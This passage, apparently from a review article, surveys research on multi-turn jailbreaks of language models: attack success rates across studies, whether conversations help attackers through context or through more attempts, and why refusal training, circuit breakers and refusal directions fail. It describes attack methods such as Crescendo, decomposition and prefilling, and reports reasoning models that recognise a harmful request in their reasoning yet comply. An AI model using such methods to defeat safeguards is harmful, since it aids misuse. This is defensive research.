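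The two Cisco studies are hard to compare because the first scored whole conversations and the second scored individual attacks. The 52 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came from a set of about 97 conversations. The share of conversations with at least one success could be anywhere from about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, to about 54%, if each occurred in a different one. The average multi-turn ASR was 64% for the open-weight models and 27.5% for the closed ones, but the difference in scoring could account for much of that gap.

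The number of attacks also limits how precisely the closed models can be ranked. If all attacks are independent, the 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 is about ±3 percentage points. Attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the margin would be about ±6 points. Eight of the 15 models, including all five from Anthropic, have multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, so their order is uncertain. The gap between this group and Gemini 3 Pro or Grok without reasoning is far too large to be due to chance.

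The unchecked labels matter most for the low rates. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes. A true ASR of 5% would then appear as nearly 10%, while a true ASR of 88% would rise by less than a point. Errors of this size are plausible. When Young had a second model recheck 500 conversations, the two judges agreed on only 78.8% of them. In Cisco's open-weight study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and fairly weak model, both ran the attacks and scored them. Hagendorff and colleagues were more careful, averaging the scores of three judge models and then scoring 100 replies themselves, with very similar results.

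Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a product that protects AI systems from attack. In its article on the closed-model study, Cisco concludes that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" and mentions the product by name. Neither study tested an external safeguard, so the results can show that models need more protection, but not that such a product provides it. Cisco's interest is a reason to be wary of the high attack success rates overall. It is a weaker reason to doubt the differences between models, especially since Hagendorff and colleagues, who work at a university and a research institute, found a similar spread.

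### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and their own tests show different trends. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that a model didn't refuse counts as a success for the attacker, the ASR fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says in its safety overview of the model that the improvement extends to "longer trajectories", meaning longer sequences of turns and actions. Built-in resistance improved greatly on these tests, but they cover only cyberattacks and the results can't be compared with Cisco's rates.

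Anthropic's tests show less change, and they suggest that a newer, more capable model is not necessarily more resistant. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation. Sonnet 4.6 had a multi-turn ASR of 13.36% in Cisco's study. The next month, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8's. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports tests of the Mythos version. It did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests.

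FAR.AI ran the most useful independent comparison of recent systems in July 2026. Its researchers attacked four systems under identical conditions, trying to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the attacks failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker could break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Breaking Grok in its weakest domain cost $24. This broadly matches Cisco's results, in which Grok and Gemini models were also the easiest to attack.

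But FAR.AI tested complete systems, with whatever safeguards the providers had in place. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, even though it had refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The two sets of tests used different attacks, but external safeguards probably stopped much of what the model itself would have let through. Customers of the two companies whose systems withstood them may therefore be better protected than the models' own refusal rates suggest.

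Finished products can still fail under multi-turn attack. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco researchers drew information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%, but that appears to be Cisco's result for Grok without reasoning across a broad mix of content, not the rate for questions about biological weapons.

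### Testing a closed model from outside

Conley and Chang say that they measured "base-model behavior". Here the term means the behavior of a model without the system prompt, content filters and other components of a finished product, though it often refers to a model before any refusal training. They could leave out their own filters, but the provider's interface doesn't necessarily show what produced a reply. A refusal might come from the model or from a classifier that the provider runs on all traffic. Young, who reached most of his models through a cloud service, acknowledges that he can't distinguish the two in his study.

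Test scores for Claude Fable 5 can include another model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when Fable 5's safeguards detect certain topics, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that the evaluators for one test of long tasks reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 could happen partway through a task, and the system recorded it in a separate log entry rather than in the reply. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, included Opus 4.8's answers, so its scores reflect both models.

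An attack test could go wrong in the same way. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reads the Fable 5.1 system card as showing that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the substitute model. If so, an outsider who attributed those successes to Fable 5.1 would be measuring the wrong model's resistance.

A provider can also hide a safeguard completely. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quotes the original system card for Fable 5 as saying that limits on help with building advanced language models "will not be visible to the user", unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this passage described an initial version of the safeguards. These limits have little to do with jailbreaks, but a provider could conceal a jailbreak filter in the same way, and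 would have a good security reason to do so. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to make all refusals look alike, which would prevent attackers, but also honest researchers, from telling which layer blocked a request.

The uncertainty affects low rates more than high ones. When attacks succeed 88% of the time, neither the model nor anything behind the interface is stopping most of them. A rate of 8% could come from the model's own resistance or from a hidden filter blocking many of the attacks. Cisco's multi-turn rates are therefore best read as minimum estimates of how often these attacks would succeed against the model alone.

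A narrow filter could have distorted Cisco's results only slightly. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, may have been running during the test. Most categories of content had only five multi-turn attacks per model. A filter that blocked every attack in five categories would have stopped 25 of about 466, lowering the ASR by at most 5.4 points. That could change the order of the eight most resistant models, but it couldn't produce the 80-point gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok. A filter covering most kinds of harmful content could have a much larger effect, and Cisco's results don't rule one out.

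Researchers can rule out the effect of external safeguards on an open-weight model by running it on their own machines. Chang and colleagues did this for only some of their eight models and used hosted interfaces for the rest. For a closed model, outsiders need the provider to switch off its safeguards during the test, as OpenAI does in its own tests, or to supply a record of which component produced each reply.

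## Whether a conversation is a distinct attack or only more attempts

Most of the models in Cisco's two studies failed more often in conversations than on single prompts. The earlier turns may lead a model to answer a request it would have refused at the start. Or a conversation may just give the attacker more tries, any one of which might work. A company needs to know which explanation is right, because limiting the number of attempts does little against an attack that depends on context.

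In August 2025, Xiaoxue Yang and five colleagues argued in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that automated multi-turn attacks work about as well as repeated single-turn attempts. They attacked versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and their comparison accounted for what an attacker learns from refusals. A multi-turn attacker usually revises the message after a refusal, while a standard single-turn test stops there, so a ten-turn conversation may give the attacker ten tries instead of one.

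*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that many failures come from the accumulated dialogue, which pushes the model towards compliance even when no single message would.

### Treating a conversation as repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* works is

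P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of single-turn attempts that would produce a given multi-turn rate:

*n* = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − *p*).

In Conley and Chang's study, GPT-5.4's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, which gives ln(0.7532)/ln(0.9726), or about ten attempts. The table shows the same calculation for five other models, and its last column shows the ASR that five independent attempts would produce.

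| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Equivalent number of attempts | ASR expected from five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 | 74.6% |
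| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 | 87.5% |

Repetition seems a plausible explanation for the rise in the first four models, since an attacker could easily make five or ten attempts in a conversation. But the two tests used different material, which may account for part of the rise. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

Nova 2 Lite doesn't fit the formula. It had almost the same single-turn rate as Grok without reasoning, so the formula predicts almost the same multi-turn rate for both, whatever the number of attempts, but the measured rates were 80 points apart. If the change of material lowered Nova's rate, it could also have raised the rates of other models, and the formula's good fit for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be a coincidence.

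### Why attempts are not independent

The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on average. If every request has a 10% chance, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 65% of requests. If half the requests have a 20% chance and the rest never work, the figure is only 45%. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, it stays at 10% however many times the attacker tries.

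Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, the average success rate is then approximately

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − C*N*<sup>−α</sup>,

where α and the constant C depend on how the chances vary between requests. Under the simple formula, if half the requests are still unanswered, doubling the attempts reduces that to a quarter. With α = 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, it only falls to 38%. After 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same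 slow improvement on 159 HarmBench prompts, although Llama 3 8B was an exception.

Because requests differ, reproducing GPT-5.4's rise would take more than ten blind attempts. An attacker who learns from refusals would need fewer, because later attempts would be better. The equivalent numbers in the table are therefore only rough illustrations.

### Evidence that repetition matters

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition alone. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open-weight model, 100 times each, with the same wording and no added conversation. None of the requests worked when sent once. After 100 attempts, a language model judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of them, while one of the researchers, checking informally, estimated about 42%.

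A cruder check, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, but some of those answers were incoherent. Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as successes, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 refusals. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same number of judged answers for both kinds of attack.

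In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with up to 50 exchanges and then with at most ten and no restarts. On GPT-5, the tighter limits cut X-Teaming's success rate from 56.6% to 31.8% and Chain of Attack's from 81.1% to 45.9%. Crescendo's rate barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Much of the success of some well-known attacks therefore comes from longer searching. But all five attacks used conversations, so the test doesn't show how well the same number of single prompts would have done.

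Another way to test the role of context is to remove some of it after a successful attack. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, replayed only the later part of the attacker's messages in a new conversation. On average, about half the messages were enough to get as far as the original attack, and more than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. Many early turns seem to help the attacker find a good message but aren't needed once it has been found. In many cases, though, the earlier messages that were kept still mattered. The method also probably understates the need for context, because every replay is another attempt and may succeed by luck.

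### Evidence that context matters

The clearest evidence comes from giving a model the same request with and without a conversation before it. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this with 1,500 scripted five-message conversations. They sent each last message both at the end of its conversation and alone, and compared the success rates on seven models. The table shows some of the largest differences and two models that resisted both versions.

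| Model | Content | Last message alone | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Illegal activities | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | Illegal activities | 27.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | Illegal activities | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Offensive content | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Illegal activities | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Illegal activities | 1.3% | 0.2% |

An attacker would need about 58 independent attempts to raise the success rate on GPT-4o Mini from 0.7% to 33.5%, but the conversations had only five messages. The script was fixed, so the attacker could not have learned from refusals either. Context must have made this model much easier to attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the conversation lowered the success rate of requests for offensive content, so context can also make a model more resistant.

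These rates depend on the scripts, which Kumarappan and Mujoo chose because they worked well. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost all of them, but Hagendorff and colleagues' adaptive attackers succeeded against the same model on 71% of requests. A fixed script gives a poor estimate of how resistant a model is, though it is good for isolating the effect of context.

The 2024 comparison by Gibbs and colleagues, described earlier, shows which format each model was weaker against. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. For GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as single messages and none only as conversations, perhaps because the model had trouble following the longer format. When models understood the question, the average success rate was 36.1% for conversations and 28.7% for single messages.

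This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each format. If every prompt worked half the time in either format, two-thirds of those that succeeded at all would succeed in only one, purely by chance. Chance would not consistently favour one format, but it can still produce an uneven split in samples as small as these. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus are consistent with as few as 12 successful attacks, five working only in conversation and one only as a single message. If those are the counts, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

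Li, Zhang and colleagues changed the conversation history but kept the final request the same. The model complied less when they reordered the earlier exchanges without changing their content, which repetition can't explain. In another test, they removed the history, turning the attack into repeated single prompts, and its success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 94% to roughly 70%. Context therefore mattered, but repeated single prompts still achieved most of the attack's success.

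Longer conversations give another reason to doubt that repetition is the whole explanation. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a simulated user pursue two harmful requests with three open-weight models. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. These are rates for individual replies, so if each turn were only another independent attempt, the fifty-first reply would be as likely to be safe as the first.

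The simulated user could still have become better at asking. Salmani and Lewis found that its messages generally looked less harmful as the conversation went on, which might mean it was applying less pressure or disguising its requests better. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of length and accumulated context. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave conversations and single prompts one attempt each at the same harmful goals and found conversations more effective, but a different method produced the single prompts, so the quality of the attacks may explain the difference, rather than the format.

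Together, these studies suggest that a conversation is more than a series of repeated attempts. Yang's group may still be right about the typical automated attack, since average results can be similar even when context matters a great deal for particular models and requests.

### An experiment to separate the two

A good test would use the same model, requests, attacker and judge under four conditions. One condition would be a single attempt, and the other three would all allow the same number of model replies.

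| Condition | Where each new message goes | Whether the attacker sees earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | New chat | No |
| Blind repetition | New chat | No |
| Repetition with feedback | New chat | Yes |
| Conversation | Same chat | Yes |

The increase in success from a single attempt to blind repetition is the effect of having more tries. Any further increase when the attacker gets feedback comes from what the attacker learns from refusals. Any increase beyond that in a conversation comes from keeping the earlier exchanges in the model's input. If the conversation adds no such increase, Yang's group is right about that attack and model.

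An attacker may write different messages for a model that keeps earlier ones in context. The researchers should therefore also replay the final message of each conversation by itself, after its original history, and after a harmless conversation of the same length. The harmless conversation would show whether length alone weakens the model's resistance. They should repeat every condition several times, which Gibbs and colleagues lacked the resources to do, and report results for each request as well as the average. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% would take about 350 requests per condition if each condition used different requests, and usually fewer if all used the same ones.

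On a hosted model, the provider's external safeguards would have to be off, because a filter that blocks repeated prompts could make conversation look more effective than it is.

### What each explanation means for defence

The obvious external safeguard against repetition is a limit on attempts. If each try against GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, stopping an attacker after three tries would keep the overall chance at 8%, compared with 24% after ten. The limit has to apply to the account, because if a user opens a new chat for every attempt, no single conversation looks suspicious. It also has to be loose enough for honest users to rephrase a question after a wrongful refusal. An attacker with many accounts can still get around it.

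Training that halved the chance of success per attempt to 1.37% would also help, lowering the ten-attempt figure from 24% to about 13%. But unless training brings the chance close to zero, a patient attacker will eventually get through. On an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine, nobody can limit the number of tries.

If context weakens the model's resistance, an attacker may never reach a limit on attempts, because they might make only one openly harmful request. In that case, the model needs training on whole dialogues, and external checks need to cover the conversation. Salmani and Lewis recommend adding up risk across turns and checking whether the user repeatedly pursues the same goal.

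Giving a filter more context can make it miss more attacks. Gibbs and colleagues ran NeMo Guardrails on GPT-3.5, and it missed 45.5% of multi-turn attacks when it checked each message alone and 62.2% when it had the full conversation. With GPT-4 it missed none, but it flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations. The researchers' own filter, also running on GPT-4, caught every multi-turn attack and flagged only 2.1% of those harmless conversations, though it flagged 35.7% of harmless ones that contained alarming words.

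Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a check that assesses the latest message without the earlier conversation that made it seem acceptable. This could work well for GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities, since the model almost always refused those requests when they were sent alone. It would fail against decomposition, where the last message is harmless by itself, so a provider would also have to check the whole conversation.

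## Why trained resistance fails in conversations

By mid-2024, several new training methods seemed to stop nearly all of the automated single-prompt attacks that researchers usually tested. The data company Scale AI then had experienced red-teamers attack four defences in ordinary multi-turn chats. In August, Li, Han and colleagues reported that the red-teamers had got harmful answers to more than half of the requests against every defence. Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each.

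All four defences started from Llama-3-8B. One used circuit breakers, a method from Zou and colleagues that disrupts a model's internal representation of harmful text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed. DERTA trains a model to stop and refuse at any point in a reply. CYGNET is a closed commercial model from Gray Swan AI with its own circuit breaker.

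| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' own test) | 70.4% |

Each figure is the share of 240 HarmBench requests on which an attack worked. The automated figures include a request if any of the six attacks succeeded on it. Up to three red-teamers tried each request; each had 30 minutes and didn't know what the others had tried. A success counted only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both judged the reply harmful.

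The paper's headline result is an attack success rate above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates. This describes LAT and CYGNET. No single automated attack beat LAT more than 5.8% of the time. Circuit breakers held up better, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

The comparison also changes both the type of attacker and the number of messages, because the automated attacks used one message and the people used many. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the study didn't test the same red-teamers with a single message. The results also leave out the unprotected Llama 3, so they don't show how much each defence helped. The study shows convincingly that these defences failed against skilled people in a chat, but not how much of the failure was due to the conversation.

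Published retests since then seem to cover only circuit breakers, and they disagree. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks for ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. These percentages fit 111 successes in 173 attempts and 83 in 153. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But when Gong and colleagues ran Crescendo on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut its success rate from 61.0% to 18.9%. The two teams used different goals and judges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues let the attacker take back and retry up to ten messages. Circuit breakers probably help in conversations, but much less against a persistent attacker.

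*X-Boundary* (2025) adapted circuit breaking and other single-turn defences to multi-turn attacks, using 1,680 safe dialogues as training data.

### Training on single prompts

Li, Han and colleagues suggest that the defences failed because their developers hadn't trained them for conversations. Refusal training often uses exchanges of one request and one reply, so it may include no examples of refusing after several friendly turns.

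Several experiments support this. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text, and found that those trained for safety on single turns lost over 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests. Training on conversations improved safety in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. *MUSE* (2025) generated adversarial dialogues with Llama-3-8B and used them to train that model, the larger Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success rates were up to 24% lower than with standard preference training, and the gains extended to models that had not produced the dialogues. Guo and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also favoured training on dialogues over single turns.

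However, *TRACE*, the training method that uses only single prompts, is evidence that the type of data does not fully explain these failures. Li, Li and colleagues replayed the users' messages from Scale AI's published conversations to Llama-3.1-8B. The original model failed in 67.97% of the conversations. Standard preference training on 400 single-prompt examples lowered the failure rate to 62.01%, while TRACE lowered it to 22.76% with the same examples.

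The extra refusals that TRACE causes can't explain most of this improvement. At its milder setting, TRACE wrongly refused about as many harmless prompts as W-DOOR, a competing method, but its average multi-turn attack success rate was 31.32%, compared with 59.28% for the other method.

There is good evidence that training on conversations helps. But TRACE worked much better than it should have if single-prompt data were the main reason for the failures. How the training uses its examples seems to matter at least as much as whether those examples are conversations.

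### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A second explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. In their test of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

They then tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that an apology rarely comes before directions for committing a crime. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

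To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much the trained model differs from the base model at each position *k* in a harmful answer:

D<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> π<sub>trained</sub>(*v* | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>) log [ π<sub>trained</sub>(*v* | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>) / π<sub>base</sub>(*v* | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>) ].

Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*, and the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. If the two models give the same probabilities, D<sub>*k*</sub> is 0. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one of which is a refusal word. If the trained model gives the refusal word a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 10%, D<sub>*k*</sub> is about 2.0. If the probabilities are 50% and 45%, D<sub>*k*</sub> is about 0.005. For both Llama and Gemma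 models, D<sub>*k*</sub> was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A plausible reason is that people who write training examples rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap because it scores only what the model writes, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever writes the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from. Consistent with this, when Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer.

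Developers can make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made it more resistant to several single-prompt attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reordered the training examples and suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training did. The effect was nearly as large between positions 20 and 100 of the reply as over the whole reply.

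But these experiments don't involve conversations. The same weakness plausibly matters there too, since a model that has already given several helpful answers is in a similar position to one that has already begun a harmful reply. Yet DERTA, whose training was meant to fix shallow refusals, was the easiest to break of the four defences Scale AI tested in conversations.

The tests of TRACE's components also count against this explanation. One component strengthens the words that lead into a refusal, and another suppresses harmful words at chosen points in an answer. Removing the first raised the average multi-turn attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 27.1% to 50.4%, while removing the second raised it only to 34.9%. If shallow refusals were the main problem in conversations, the second component should probably have mattered more. Shallow refusal is well established for the models that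 Qi and colleagues tested, but its role in multi-turn failures is still mostly a guess.

### One direction for refusal

Refusals may also depend on a small part of what happens inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference:

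*r* = μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>.

Both averages are long lists of numbers, so their difference, *r*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If the lists had only two numbers, the averages might be (5, 1) and (1, 1). Their difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two groups. The researchers computed this difference at many places in the model and chose the one that controlled refusals best.

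When they removed that direction from the model's activations, refusals of 100 harmful requests dropped sharply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. These results are strong because changing the direction both reduced and increased refusals.

Later work suggests that describing refusal as a single direction is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Some components of refusal also remained after the researchers removed a direction. Arditi and colleagues' own results show that the system prompt matters too. After they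 edited Llama-2-7B to remove the direction, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without its usual system prompt, but only 22.6% with it.

Their tests used single prompts, and there is little evidence from conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the activation along this direction in Llama-3-8B during a multi-turn attack and found that it fell from 2.35 for the direct request to about zero by the third turn. However, activation is also low in harmless conversations, so the fall may only show that the messages looked harmless. This research explains very well why someone with access to a model's parameters can remove its refusals, but it explains much less about why a chat user can get past them.

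### Conversations that make harmful replies look harmless

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested more directly how a conversation affects a model's internal representations. They trained small classifiers on single-turn prompts and replies from the circuit breaker data to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by the model's activations. On held-out examples of the same kind, the classifiers were 99.7% accurate for Llama-3-8B and 99.9% accurate for the version with circuit breakers.

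The researchers then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand. They kept the final harmful reply the same and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. As they added turns, the classifiers generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, usually with the sharpest drop between one turn and two. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the classifiers labelled far more tokens as harmful. Since the reply was identical each time, the context must have caused the change.

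This would explain why circuit breakers do worse in conversations. They act when the model's internal representation resembles those of the harmful examples in training, but after a gradual conversation, the representation of the same harmful text no longer does. The method relies on harmful output having similar representations however the attacker obtained it, which doesn't seem to be true for these attacks.

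The researchers ran two further tests to see which part of the conversation matters. In the first, they put the entire history into one user message, and the classifications hardly changed. Earlier replies can therefore affect how a model represents the next one even if the model didn't write them. In the second, they prevented the model from using its earlier replies. This made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

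Of the four explanations, this one is the most closely connected to real multi-turn failures, but the evidence comes from five conversations, one kind of attack and two versions of one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose attacks that had succeeded, so they can't say whether failed attacks look different. They acknowledge that the classifiers, which were trained on single prompts, may have been reacting to some other difference between a single prompt and a long chat.

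### Noticing harm without refusing

A model's activations can still carry signs of harm during a jailbreak. *TrajGuard* (2026) followed activations during jailbreaks and found that they often started among those of harmless requests but drifted toward the harmful region as the model wrote its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took partly written replies and inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn. The activations at these markers separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the replies went on, while the activations at the words of the reply gave a much weaker signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined only the activations at the words of the reply, so they may have missed a signal elsewhere in the model.

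Noticing harm and refusing may also be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in a model's internal representations. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

Reasoning models sometimes recognize that they should refuse a request but comply anyway. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) labelled 6,750 turns from three such models in long conversations. In up to 13.8% of its turns, a small Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that the request broke the rules and that it should refuse, then gave the harmful answer. Making the model better at detecting harm would not fix these failures.

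In other cases, the model infers a harmful goal from scattered pieces but refuses it less reliably than one stated openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a reasoning model with extra safety training. Both refused every request that stated the harmful goal openly. When they had to infer the goal from fragments, one version gave unsafe responses 18% of the time and the other 45%. The fragments were all in one long input, so this wasn't a multi-turn test, but decomposition attacks create the same difficulty.

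Given these studies, multi-turn failures probably have more than one cause. Some models may fail to detect what a conversation is leading to, while others may detect it and answer anyway, so training that fixes the first problem might not fix the second.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A normal test records one reply to each request, and this can hide how close a model came to answering. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, published in October, propose measuring the probability of all the harmful replies the model could have given:

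H<sub>*L*</sub>(*x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*), summed over every continuation *y* of *L* tokens that a judge labels harmful.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 70% of the time and then always refuses. The other 30% of the time it starts with "Sure", and 80% of those replies are harmful. A test that always takes the most likely token will record a refusal every time, but the harmful reachability is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

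There are too many possible continuations to add up, so Kapoor and colleagues keep at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stop after eight tokens. Another language model then judges these continuations, at most 256 in total. The researchers' estimate excludes the probability of all other continuations, so it is lower than the true value if the judge is right. To measure how the estimate changes under attack, they take its highest value over all the prompts the attacker tries.

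The researchers tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. All four refused every request when they chose the most likely token at each step. In the table below, the second column shows reachability for the plain requests, and the third shows the highest reachability across 18 known jailbreak templates. For the last column, they sampled 100 answers per template for 30 of the requests and counted how many requests got at least one harmful answer.

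| Model | Plain requests | With 18 templates | Requests answered harmfully at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

On plain requests, reachability was about 100 times higher for Mistral than for Llama, even though a normal test would rate them equally safe. The difference matters when an attacker can try again. Over ten random samples, a 21.1% chance of a harmful answer per sample grows to about 91%, while a 0.2% chance grows to only 2%.

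But a model with a low figure on plain requests can still fail under attack. The two Qwen models looked almost as safe as Llama on plain requests, but did worse than Mistral once the researchers applied the templates. The measure is more informative on the attack prompts themselves. Across 540 combinations of request and template per model, its rank correlation with the actual rate of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73. The 100% figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because each is based on 1,800 answers per request, which gives judging errors many chances to accumulate.

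Eight tokens are barely enough for an opening phrase, so the measure mostly captures how likely a model is to start complying. That fits Qi and colleagues' finding that much of a model's safety depends on the first few words of its response. Kapoor and colleagues used only single prompts, and nobody seems to have measured how reachability changes over a conversation. If it rose steadily while the model was still refusing, that would show that context weakens refusal before the model complies, and the rise could serve as an early warning.

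### Removing refusals by changing the model

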